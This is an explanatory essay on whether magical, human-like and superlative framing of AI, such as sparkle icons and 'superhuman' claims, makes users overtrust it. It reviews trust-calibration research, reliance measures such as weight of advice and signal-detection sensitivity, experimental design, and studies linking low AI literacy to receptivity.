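# Does magical framing of AI make users overtrust it?

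## What magical, human-like and superlative framing mean

People seldom encounter artificial intelligence (AI) without some framing, which is how someone describes or presents a system, as distinct from what the system can do. A wand icon on a writing tool is magical framing, a chatbot's first name is human-like framing, and a company's announcement that its new model beats every human expert is superlative framing. Some critics think that certain framings lead people to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants, and so to miss its mistakes. Engineers and psychologists were studying misplaced trust in machines in cockpits, on ships and in factories long before ChatGPT, and the critics' worry is easiest to examine using the terms from that research.

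Magical framing presents AI as wondrous, supernatural or beyond explanation. *(Un)making AI Magic* (Lupetti and Murray-Rust, 2024) collects several product names of this kind from the industry, including "AI Magic Tools", the heading under which Runway introduced its generative image and video software. Human-like (or anthropomorphic) framing describes AI as if it had a human mind, feelings or social role. Microsoft's Copilot is named after a job, and the web browsers Opera and Brave have assistants called Aria and Leo (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025, *Imposing AI*). Superlative framing presents a system as the best, the most advanced or close to perfect, and the claim may be true. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) gives an example from 2017, when researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, used the word "superhuman" for the play of a program that had trained only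 against itself.

"Magic" has several senses even within design research. In *Magic in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)*, Cooney and Vinel (2025) distinguish the experiential sense, as in a magical moment, from supernatural magic and stage illusions, and they think all three could be useful to robot designers. A customer who calls a product magical may mean only that it was delightful.

### Where the framings overlap

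In practice, the three framings overlap. Lupetti and Murray-Rust suggest that a program that converses or does creative work can look like magic partly because only people once seemed able to do these things. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that people who hear that a system can "think" or "reason" may infer awe-inducing abilities that it lacks. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played an unexpected 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a Wired reporter used all three framings, writing of "moments of genius", "mysterious talents" and a move that no human would make.

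Seeing a spirit in a machine is different from seeing a person in it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish anthropomorphism from animism, the attribution of life, soul or spirit. Someone may hold a river sacred without thinking it has a human psychology. The two seem to be connected, though not in the same way everywhere. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues, who asked people to interpret scenes of humans interacting with robots. Animistic beliefs were associated with attributing thought to the robot among East Asian participants and with attributing emotion to it among Western participants.

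These framings overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate in experiments. Members of the public who supplied metaphors for *From tools to thieves* (2025) compared AI to a genie and to "a wizard in a vast library of spells". A wizard is magical, human and very capable. If a study found that people trusted an AI described as a wizard more than one described as a tool, that result alone would not show which of the three qualities caused the difference.

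### Magic in the interface

Software used magical imagery before the current AI boom. Photoshop had a magic-wand icon for automatic selection in 1989, and Steve Jobs described the first iPhone's touchscreen in 2007 as "working like magic". Beignon and colleagues mention both precedents but think the scale is new. Over four months, they gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions of recent AI-related changes in 53 programs and apps, and found that these usually marked AI features with spark icons and mauve gradients. Much of the collection came from software that they and their acquaintances used, so it can't show how common these markers are across the whole market.

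For *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) spent an hour with each of 12 AI writing tools in May 2024. They found magic-like elements in nine, tool-like elements in ten and agent-like elements, such as a chat window or a persona, in seven, so most of the tools combined at least two of these types. The magic-like elements included controls as well as pictures, with one-click operation, few settings and little provision for revising the result. Such controls could affect reliance even without any mystique, because a writer who cannot steer or inspect an output has fewer chances to notice what is wrong with it.

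The most common magical image is now the four-pointed sparkle. Google researchers Pozos and Schmidt write in *All That Sparkles Is AI* that the company began using it for AI features in the mid-2010s, standardised it in 2023 and had nearly 100 different sparkle icons across its products in 2024. Amazon's design guidelines, Cloudscape (2024), describe it as "the consolidated symbol" for generative AI. Some companies chose it for its magical connotations. In Fast Company's *How the sparkles emoji took over AI*, Zoom's lead product designer, Madison Holbrook, says that it captures the "almost magical quality of AI", and the head of Wix Studio gives a similar reason. Dan Saffer, who teaches human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that magic had much to do with it and thinks firms were mostly copying each other, but he worries that such a vague symbol sets unrealistic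 expectations.

Users may not see the sparkle icon as magical. Google's studies, with 2,000 participants in eight countries, found that people recognised the sparkle as a sign of AI but had no consistent idea of what "AI" meant. They cared about whether they could trust the information, and one said, "I only care if it's right." In Big Medium's *your sparkles are fizzling*, a designer complains that the icon has come to mark unfinished, probably broken features. If users read it that way, a sparkle would lower their trust. Pozos and Schmidt leave even the icon's effect on adoption to future research.

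### Enchanted determinism

Campolo and Crawford give the most developed statement of the worry. They define "enchanted determinism" as a discourse about deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data. It presents these systems as magical and "outside the scope of present scientific knowledge", yet also as able to detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and social character. People would normally be cautious about a process that nobody can explain, but a record of accurate prediction removes that caution, and the mystery then adds to the systems' prestige.

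Campolo and Crawford take their terms from the sociologist Max Weber, who called the modern world disenchanted because people believed that they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning is entirely calculation, yet its results still surprise the experts. Enchanted determinism therefore differs from ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failings, because it operates when a system succeeds, at least by the criteria its makers selected. It also isn't only marketing, since people use magical language to warn as well as to boast. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, compared the play of the program AlphaZero to "chess from another dimension", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell also called deep learning "still a kind of magic", admitting that nobody knew why it worked so well. François Chollet and Ali Rahimi, both then at Google, spoke of "magic spells"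 and "alchemy" to criticize their own field.

One danger Campolo and Crawford describe bears directly on reliance. Researchers had shown that a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. Someone who knew only that the classifier was usually right would have had no warning of the error. But Campolo and Crawford's main concern is responsibility. If a system is beyond understanding, its makers can say they could not have known what it would do. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) extends that argument to law. Campolo and Crawford's evidence consists of public statements and published cases, so it is about how people talk about AI, not what users do after hearing such talk.

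Lupetti and Murray-Rust write more directly about individual users, who they say are more likely to miscalibrate their trust when the language of magic inflates a system's capabilities. They also quote a warning from Wolf and colleagues that "enchanted" users will probably make inappropriate decisions. They did not test these claims. They studied 52 projects by design students in Delft, of which 18 used principles of stage magic, such as concealing the mechanism, and 15 treated AI as an entity with supernatural powers. Only three set out to expose how the technology worked. The projects are evidence that designers are susceptible to the enchantment too, though they concede that the framing of the course may have played a part. Lupetti and Murray-Rust would not abolish enchantment. They compare it to a cartoon, which people can enjoy without believing that the characters think.

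### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether users who see AI as magical make worse decisions depends on both trust and reliance, which everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, for instance by accepting a suggested diagnosis or leaving the autopilot on.

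People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of automation. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how people will then perform, so misuse is not always the user's fault.

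Calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's capability, and overtrust is trust that exceeds the capability. Suppose a program correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about filling in tax forms but only 60 of 100 about tax law. Someone who expects 95 correct answers on both is well calibrated about the forms but overtrusts the program about the law. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. Magical framing seems most likely to harm functional specificity because, as Beignon and colleagues complain, it suggests a tool that is good for everything and doesn't mention its limits.

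*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that this vocabulary is limited because it developed around machines with bounded tasks and outputs that were fairly easy to measure. A general chatbot has no single level of accuracy, so anyone who says users overtrust it has to say for which task.

Whether a framing misleads also depends on what the system can do. "Superhuman" accurately describes a program that beats every human Go player, but not one that reads X-rays worse than a radiologist. Some claims are true of a particular test but misleading as general statements. Campolo and Crawford discuss a 2018 article whose title said that neural networks were more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from faces. In its test the software was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. The title was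 true of that test, but the test used pictures of white people from a dating site and judges hired online. It shows very little about human ability in general, and a reader who took the title as a general fact would overtrust the software. Conversely, a person who underrates a system may judge it more accurately after hearing it praised. And because the systems keep improving, a slogan that was an exaggeration when an experimenter tested it may be accurate for a later model.

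### From a description to a missed error

Critics worry that framing changes what people believe about a system, which changes how much they trust it, then how much they rely on it, and that this reliance lets errors through. The middle of this causal chain resembles the sequence that Lee and See adopt from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Any step may fail to lead to the next, so evidence for one is not evidence for the one after it.

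Framing may leave beliefs unchanged, as with the Google participants who saw a sparkle and thought only "AI". It may also change them in an unexpected direction. Beignon and colleagues suggest that the magic metaphor prepares users for inaccurate results, because a failed spell seems to need only another try with slightly different words.

Believing that AI is powerful does not necessarily make people trust it. One contributor to *From tools to thieves* compared AI to the man behind the curtain in The Wizard of Oz, because it would end up controlling everything from behind the scenes. This person thought AI was extremely capable but plainly did not trust it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) explains such cases by separating trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality. For example, people strongly distrust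 autonomous weapons even though these might be more efficient than soldiers.

Researchers have studied the step from trust to reliance the longest. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Operators may trust an automatic system but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Everett and colleagues report that some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, while others say they distrust AI but follow it anyway. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either, an influence that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

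Reliance on AI does harm only when the output is wrong and the person would otherwise have done better. Most reliance on an accurate system is sensible, however researchers score it. Willingness to use AI, which Tully and colleagues have linked to finding it magical, is an even less direct measure of missed errors. Even a complacent attitude does not guarantee that someone will miss errors. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect.

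An experimenter can also test the whole chain at once by describing the same system differently to two randomly chosen groups, planting errors in its output, and counting how many each group accepts. A difference would show that the description did harm, even if it was unclear whether it did so by changing users' trust.

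## How overtrust is measured

Many studies use easier measures than planting errors and counting how many of them people accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Their searches returned 729 results, but only 22 studies met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people followed the AI at the right times. Several excluded studies recorded only how accurate people's final answers were or how often people agreed with the AI.

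### Questionnaires and stated willingness

A trust questionnaire asks people how much they agree with statements such as "The system is reliable". It is cheap to run and can show whether a description changes people's attitudes. But the score is often hard to interpret because many questionnaires ask about several things at once. Everett and colleagues point out that one widely used scale combines "The system is reliable" with "The system has integrity". A description that made a chatbot sound honest could therefore raise the chatbot's trust score without changing anyone's view of its accuracy.

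Even a questionnaire about accuracy alone usually can't show overtrust, because nobody knows what level of accuracy a given rating corresponds to. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a program. Participants who saw only the advice rated their trust at 4.45 out of 7 on average. Half of the advice was wrong by design, so their trust may have been too high, but the rating doesn't show how often they expected the program to be right. A researcher could instead ask people how many of the next 100 answers they expect to be right, and compare their estimates with the system's record.

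Trust ratings can also stay the same when behaviour changes. Half of the participants in the same experiment saw highlights on the words that had influenced the program. Their average trust rating was almost identical, at 4.40. But when their first answer was wrong and the program's was right, they switched to its answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% among those who saw no highlights.

Asking people whether they would use or rely on a system gets a little closer to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), and stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The answers also depend on which AI people have in mind. Everett and colleagues describe a survey of 48,340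 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI.

Willingness to use AI is receptivity, not overtrust. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, argues that use or acceptance alone doesn't show whether trust is well calibrated. Someone who eagerly adopts a program that does a task better than they do has made a good decision, even if a silly advertisement prompted it.

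### Agreement and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It records behaviour, but *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that it can't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already thought the same. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of two-option questions and a person who never sees its answers is right on 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree on 62%.

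One solution is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. For numerical questions, researchers can then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first guesses that a jar holds 400 sweets, hears an AI estimate of 600 and settles on 550, the weight given to the AI's advice is 150/200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used this measure in its third experiment instead of simply comparing final answers, because a person whose final answer is close to the AI's may have moved a long way or may have started nearby.

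The ratio is unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who guesses 598, hears 600 and settles on 604 gets a weight of 3, although they barely changed their mind. Researchers therefore have to decide which cases to discard and how to treat extreme values. In one analysis, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) kept only cases in which the advice was at least five units from the first answer, and cut off weights below 0 or above 1. These choices can affect the result, so it helps to make them before seeing the data.

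An average weight also doesn't show whether a framing led more people to change their answers or led the same people to change them further. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) measured these effects separately when it compared AI with human advice. In three of its four tasks, more people changed their answers after AI advice than after human advice, but in the fourth, which involved sarcasm, human advice had the larger effect.

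Weight of advice alone can't show overreliance. The person who moved from 400 to 550 sweets did well if the jar held 560 and badly if it held 410, but the weight is 0.75 in both cases.

### Switching to wrong advice

For questions with a few fixed options, the equivalent measure is the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times people switched to the system's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. This excludes answers on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, but it doesn't distinguish switches to correct answers from switches to wrong ones.

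The most informative version of this measure counts only the cases where a person had the right answer, saw the AI's wrong answer and switched to it. If a magical description makes such switches more common, it has caused overreliance, regardless of how much people say they trust the AI.

Such a switch is sometimes reasonable. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a user can't tell which answers are wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time, even though the user will sometimes abandon a correct answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines over-relying as following the AI more often than a perfectly rational person with the same information would. By that definition, someone can accept several wrong answers and still rely on the AI too little. Guo and colleagues point out that people in experiments often do worse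 than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, even though most of their losses come from accepting its mistakes.

### Trust games

Some researchers measure trust with the trust game, a task from experimental economics played with real money. One player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. In some versions, the second player is an AI. Senders lose money if their trust is misplaced, so they have more at stake than when they answer a questionnaire. But Everett and colleagues doubt that the game works as well with AI, because an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does, and the sender may just be guessing how somebody programmed it.

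The game also measures generosity more than trust in the AI's accuracy. A person might send an AI a lot of money and still check its arithmetic. Even as a measure of misplaced generosity, the game would show overtrust only if the researcher knew how much the AI would return and people sent more than that justified. It is simpler to pay participants for correct answers, as Schemmer and colleagues did at 12 cents each, so that people who accept bad advice earn less.

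### Appropriate reliance as two rates

People rely on AI appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. These are separate skills, and a single combined score doesn't show how well someone does on each. Someone who always accepts advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, and the scores are reversed for someone who always rejects it.

Schemmer and colleagues measure each rate only where the person and the AI first disagreed:

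- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those in which the person was right and the AI wrong.

This excludes cases where the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. An older method counts a person who stuck with the shared wrong answer as overreliant, even though the AI may have had no influence on them. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' method.

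Experiments that ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's could underestimate how much people rely on AI in ordinary use. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and most people who consult a chatbot don't write down their own view first.

### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

A framing can change the two rates by making people more willing to accept anything the AI produces, or by making them worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) adapted that approach in *Beyond AI advice* to people deciding whether to take advice.

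Let H be the share of correct advice that people follow and F the share of wrong advice that they follow. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d' of 0 means people follow wrong advice as often as right advice, and a higher value means they distinguish the two better. The criterion measures how willing people are to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. It is negative for people who tend to accept advice, positive for people who tend to reject it, and 0 for people who accept right advice as often as they reject wrong advice.

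In an invented example, an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. One group of users reads a plain description of the AI, and another reads a magical one.

| | Plain description | Magical description |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 84% | 82% |
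| H | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| c | −0.51 | −1.08 |

Users who read the magical description accepted 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 8, but only four more of its right answers, so their accuracy fell. A company that tracked only agreement would still consider the description a success. The lower c means users were more willing to accept whatever the AI produced. The lower d' means they were also worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, perhaps because they checked less.

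Users' accuracy fell because d' fell. If c had dropped to −1.08 while d' stayed at 1.53, users would have followed about 77 of the right answers and 12 or 13 of the wrong ones, and their accuracy would have risen slightly, to about 85%. In Berger and colleagues' mathematical model, too, taking more advice improves decisions if the AI is more accurate than the person. So a description that makes people more compliant can lead them to accept more errors and still improve their results overall.

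Guo and colleagues make a similar separation by measuring how much each kind of error lowers people's scores. They first calculate the score an ideal decision-maker would get by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, then the score if that decision-maker had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between the second score and people's actual score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

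The analysis so far treats every mistake as equally harmful, which is seldom true. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. In the example, users with the plain description rejected eight right answers and accepted eight wrong ones, while those with the magical description rejected four right answers and accepted 14 wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the magical description raises the total harm from 48 to 74. It lowers the total from 24 to 22 if rejecting a right answer is twice as harmful as accepting a wrong one.

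Real users may also be reluctant to take an AI's advice before any framing is applied. Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people resisted advice and were poor at judging it. The values aren't comparable with those in the invented example, which includes answers that users would have given anyway. In one dataset, the AI was 87% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews and people were 51% accurate, so they would have done better by following it more, and a framing that raised their trust might have helped.

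An increase in appropriate reliance doesn't prove that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the study warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish them.

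d' has no finite value when a participant follows every correct answer, because H is then 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common remedy. It added 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances, so 80 out of 80 would become 80.5 out of 81. It did the same for false alarms.

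### What a causal test requires

To show that a framing causes overreliance, researchers have to randomly assign people to different descriptions of the AI. Otherwise, people who already trust AI might choose the product with the magical name, and their existing trust would be mistaken for an effect of the name. Random assignment also makes agreement rates more useful, because answers that people would have given anyway should be about equally common in both groups. A difference in agreement between the groups then reflects the description.

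The descriptions should also differ only in the framing under study, which rules out simply comparing a "wizard" with a "tool".

Both groups also need to use the same system and preferably see the same outputs. This is hard to arrange with a live chatbot, because people who think it is a genius may ask it harder questions and so get more wrong answers. Fixed or simulated outputs avoid this problem but make the experiment less realistic. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI, and 20 used lay people or online workers, who might behave differently from professionals with something at stake.

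Researchers must know which outputs are wrong, and participants must have some chance of noticing. The proportion of errors also matters. Schemmer and colleagues used a program that was 86% accurate on hotel reviews generally, but they picked a set in which it was wrong half the time. This gave them plenty of mistakes to study, but it also meant that a participant who correctly judged the program's usual accuracy would have trusted it too much in the experiment. Errors are often much rarer in real work, which may make them harder for human supervisors to catch.

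These requirements suit questions with definite answers better than conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, users may accept one sentence and reject the next, and an early suggestion can influence the rest of the conversation. They propose tracking how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version and whether users click on its sources. Researchers can still plant factual errors in conversations, but this method doesn't carry over to advice on questions such as whether to leave a partner.

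The number of participants an experiment needs depends on the measure. In the invented example, the share of wrong advice that users followed rose from 40% to 70%. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 40 independent decisions about wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting the fall in accuracy from 84% to 82% would take about 5,500 decisions per group, and more in practice, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. If that many people were split into two groups and each person answered 16 questions, each group would make about 2,500 decisions.

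A small experiment that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a real one. To conclude that a framing has no important effect, researchers can use equivalence testing. They decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, such as a change of five percentage points in the share of wrong advice that people follow. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval runs from −2 to +3 points, any effect is probably too small to matter. If it runs from −4 to +16, the result is also "not significant", but the framing could be doing serious harm. Berger and colleagues use a Bayesian version of this method and treat differences of less than one percentage point as practically zero.

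Schemmer and colleagues concluded that highlighting words had not simply made people follow the program more often, because the fall in the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, from 71.9% to 69.5%, was not statistically significant. But their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about five. The highlights raised the rate at which people followed correct advice by nine points, so the data can't rule out an equally large increase for wrong advice.

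## Seeing AI as magical: awe, superstition and religious priming

Hardly any study of magic and AI meets these requirements. Researchers have mostly measured how magical people already find AI and tested whether those who find it more magical are more eager to use it. The most extensive work of this kind is *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025). Across seven studies, people with lower AI literacy, meaning less objective knowledge of how AI works and where it is used, were usually more willing to use it.

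In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives whom Tully and colleagues surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

Tully and colleagues think that people who know less about AI find it more attractive because it seems magical to them and inspires awe, the feeling people have when something exceeds their understanding of the world. Someone who doesn't know how software could predict whether a joke is funny may assume that it has a sense of humour, which makes the prediction seem magical. Someone who knows that the software is matching patterns in data feels less awe.

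### Who wants to use AI

The first study compared 27 countries. It measured literacy with an index of AI "talent", which includes the number of people with AI job titles and activity on programming sites. It measured receptivity with a 2021 survey that asked adults whether they agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. On average, agreement was about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score of another (B = −8.80 on a logarithmic scale).

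This is weak evidence about individuals, because the index mostly reflects a country's specialists, who are a small share of the people surveyed. Countries with more AI talent also tend to be richer and better educated. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, the coefficient shrank to −5.27. One of the four statements was that AI will profoundly change the respondent's daily life, which a person who dreads AI could agree with.

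In the other six studies, individuals took a multiple-choice test of 25 or 17 questions. The table shows how receptivity changed with each extra correct answer, and how much it differed between people whose scores were one standard deviation apart.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Per correct answer | Per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 students | Use of a chatbot for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | −0.2 |
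| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools over six months (1–5) | −0.09 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four survey statements (1–7) | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers, distinctly human tasks | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 | −0.4 |
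| 7 | Same sample, other tasks | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks (1–7) | +0.08 | +0.2 |

Literacy explained about 10% of the variation in receptivity in Study 4 but only about 0.5% in Study 5.

The student study comes closest to measuring overreliance. Students read a one-page report by ChatGPT and said how they would use such a tool for four assignments. The lowest option was not to use it, the fourth was to check its text for errors before submitting it, and the fifth was to submit the text as written. Only the move from the fourth option to the fifth involves giving up checking, but the average score also reflects whether students would use AI at all.

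Study 3 measured past use instead of intentions. People with lower AI literacy reported using tools such as ChatGPT more often, although they scored lower on a scale of general readiness to adopt new technology.

The test questions may account for some of the link. One question in the 17-item version asks where AI typically excels, and "creativity" is scored as wrong. A person who thinks AI is creative therefore loses a mark and also has a reason to let it write a story. But the link remained when Tully and colleagues counted only the questions about technical understanding.

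### Magic, awe and capability

Study 4 was the first to measure how magical AI seemed to participants. They took the literacy test and then rated seven statements, including "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". They also said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for tasks such as creating a recipe or recommending what to do on a date. For each extra correct answer on the test, participants rated AI 0.09 points less magical, and their preference for it was 0.10 points lower.

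Tully and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables passes through a third. Seeing AI as magical accounted for an estimated 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 points (95% confidence interval), or roughly a fifth of the link on these rounded figures.

Study 5 also measured awe, with statements such as "I have goosebumps and gasp". Each extra correct answer on the literacy test was associated with scores 0.13 points lower for magic and 0.14 points lower for awe, but only 0.04 points lower for receptivity. The estimated path from literacy through magic and then awe to receptivity was 0.02 to 0.05 points, about as large as the total association between literacy and receptivity.

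That makes wonder look much more important than it did in Study 4, but some of the questions overlap. A person who feels "witness to something grand" when thinking about AI will probably also agree that AI will profoundly change their life, and Tully and colleagues counted that agreement as receptivity. The analysis also can't show whether wonder or receptivity came first. People who enjoy using AI may come to find it magical.

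Study 5 also suggests that finding AI magical is different from thinking it is capable. People with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable of tasks such as driving a car and writing a news article, by 0.07 points for each question they missed. They were also more afraid of AI's effect on humanity. In a later check with 203 people and 26 tasks, AI literacy had no clear relation to perceived capability (B = 0.01, p = .531). So it isn't certain that people with lower AI literacy think AI is less capable, but neither result suggests that they want to use it because they overestimate what it can do.

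However, someone may think AI is capable of writing a news article and still expect mistakes in it. Tully and colleagues did not ask participants how often AI would be wrong, so their results can't show whether anyone overtrusted it. If seeing AI as magical attracts people to it without convincing them that it is reliable, some of them might still check its work.

### Tasks that seem to need a person

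If AI seems magical because it does things that only people once could, literacy should matter less for tasks that don't seem distinctly human. In Study 6, the link was weaker for such tasks. Study 7 tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning people to one of two lists of ten tasks, matched by field. The first list included writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet, and the second included checking facts and sources for one. More literate people were less keen on AI for the first list but keener on it for the second.

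This reversal is the best evidence for the theory, but Study 7 didn't measure whether either list seemed magical. The reversal may instead have occurred because more knowledgeable people were better at telling which tasks suited AI. Lee and See would call this functional specificity.

Careless answers could also produce the reversal. People who click at random would get about 4 of the 17 test questions right and give much the same ratings to any list of tasks. The coefficients imply that people with about that score would like AI equally on both lists. Tully and colleagues screened participants with attention checks, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

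Greater receptivity is not necessarily a mistake either. Tully and colleagues ran these studies when chatbots were much weaker than they are now, so an expert might sensibly have preferred a human for creative work. They expect the link between expertise and receptivity could change as AI improves.

### A magical description assigned at random

In a supplementary study, Tully and colleagues assigned 1,032 Americans to read one of two descriptions of AI-generated music. One called it "enchanting and magical", said that technology "inexplicably" turned emotions into songs, and described AI as "an artist in its own right". The other called it "practical and efficient" and described AI as "a capable and reliable composing tool". Everyone then rated how likely they would be to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday.

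The two descriptions had almost the same effect. On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to use AI, readers of the magical description averaged 0.02 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.27. The data are hard to reconcile with an average advantage for the magical description of much more than a quarter of a point, which makes this null result more informative than most.

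Tully and colleagues nonetheless describe the study as "directional evidence" that thinking about capability and efficiency weakens the link between literacy and receptivity. The correlation was −0.12 among readers of the magical description and −0.06 among the others, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test (p = .382).

The result also gives little support to their suggestion that marketers promote "an aura of magic" to customers with low AI literacy while taking care not to exploit them. Even for a person one standard deviation below the average literacy score, the estimates imply that the magical description increased the likelihood of use by only about 0.14 points.

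A better experiment might still find an effect. Both descriptions praised AI, so both could have made it more attractive than a neutral description would. The magical version also called AI an artist, which makes it sound human-like. Tully and colleagues didn't check whether this version made AI seem more magical to participants. Participants also received no output from the AI, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would miss its errors.

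### AI predictions and horoscopes

Some people may treat an AI's predictions as others treat a horoscope. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues investigated this with 238 participants, who filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read invented predictions about their own investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology, and rated each one for validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal it seemed.

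People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's. With other traits held constant, each additional point in a person's rating of the astrological prediction was associated with a 0.31-point higher rating of the AI prediction. People whose belief in the paranormal was one standard deviation above average also rated the AI prediction's validity about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale.

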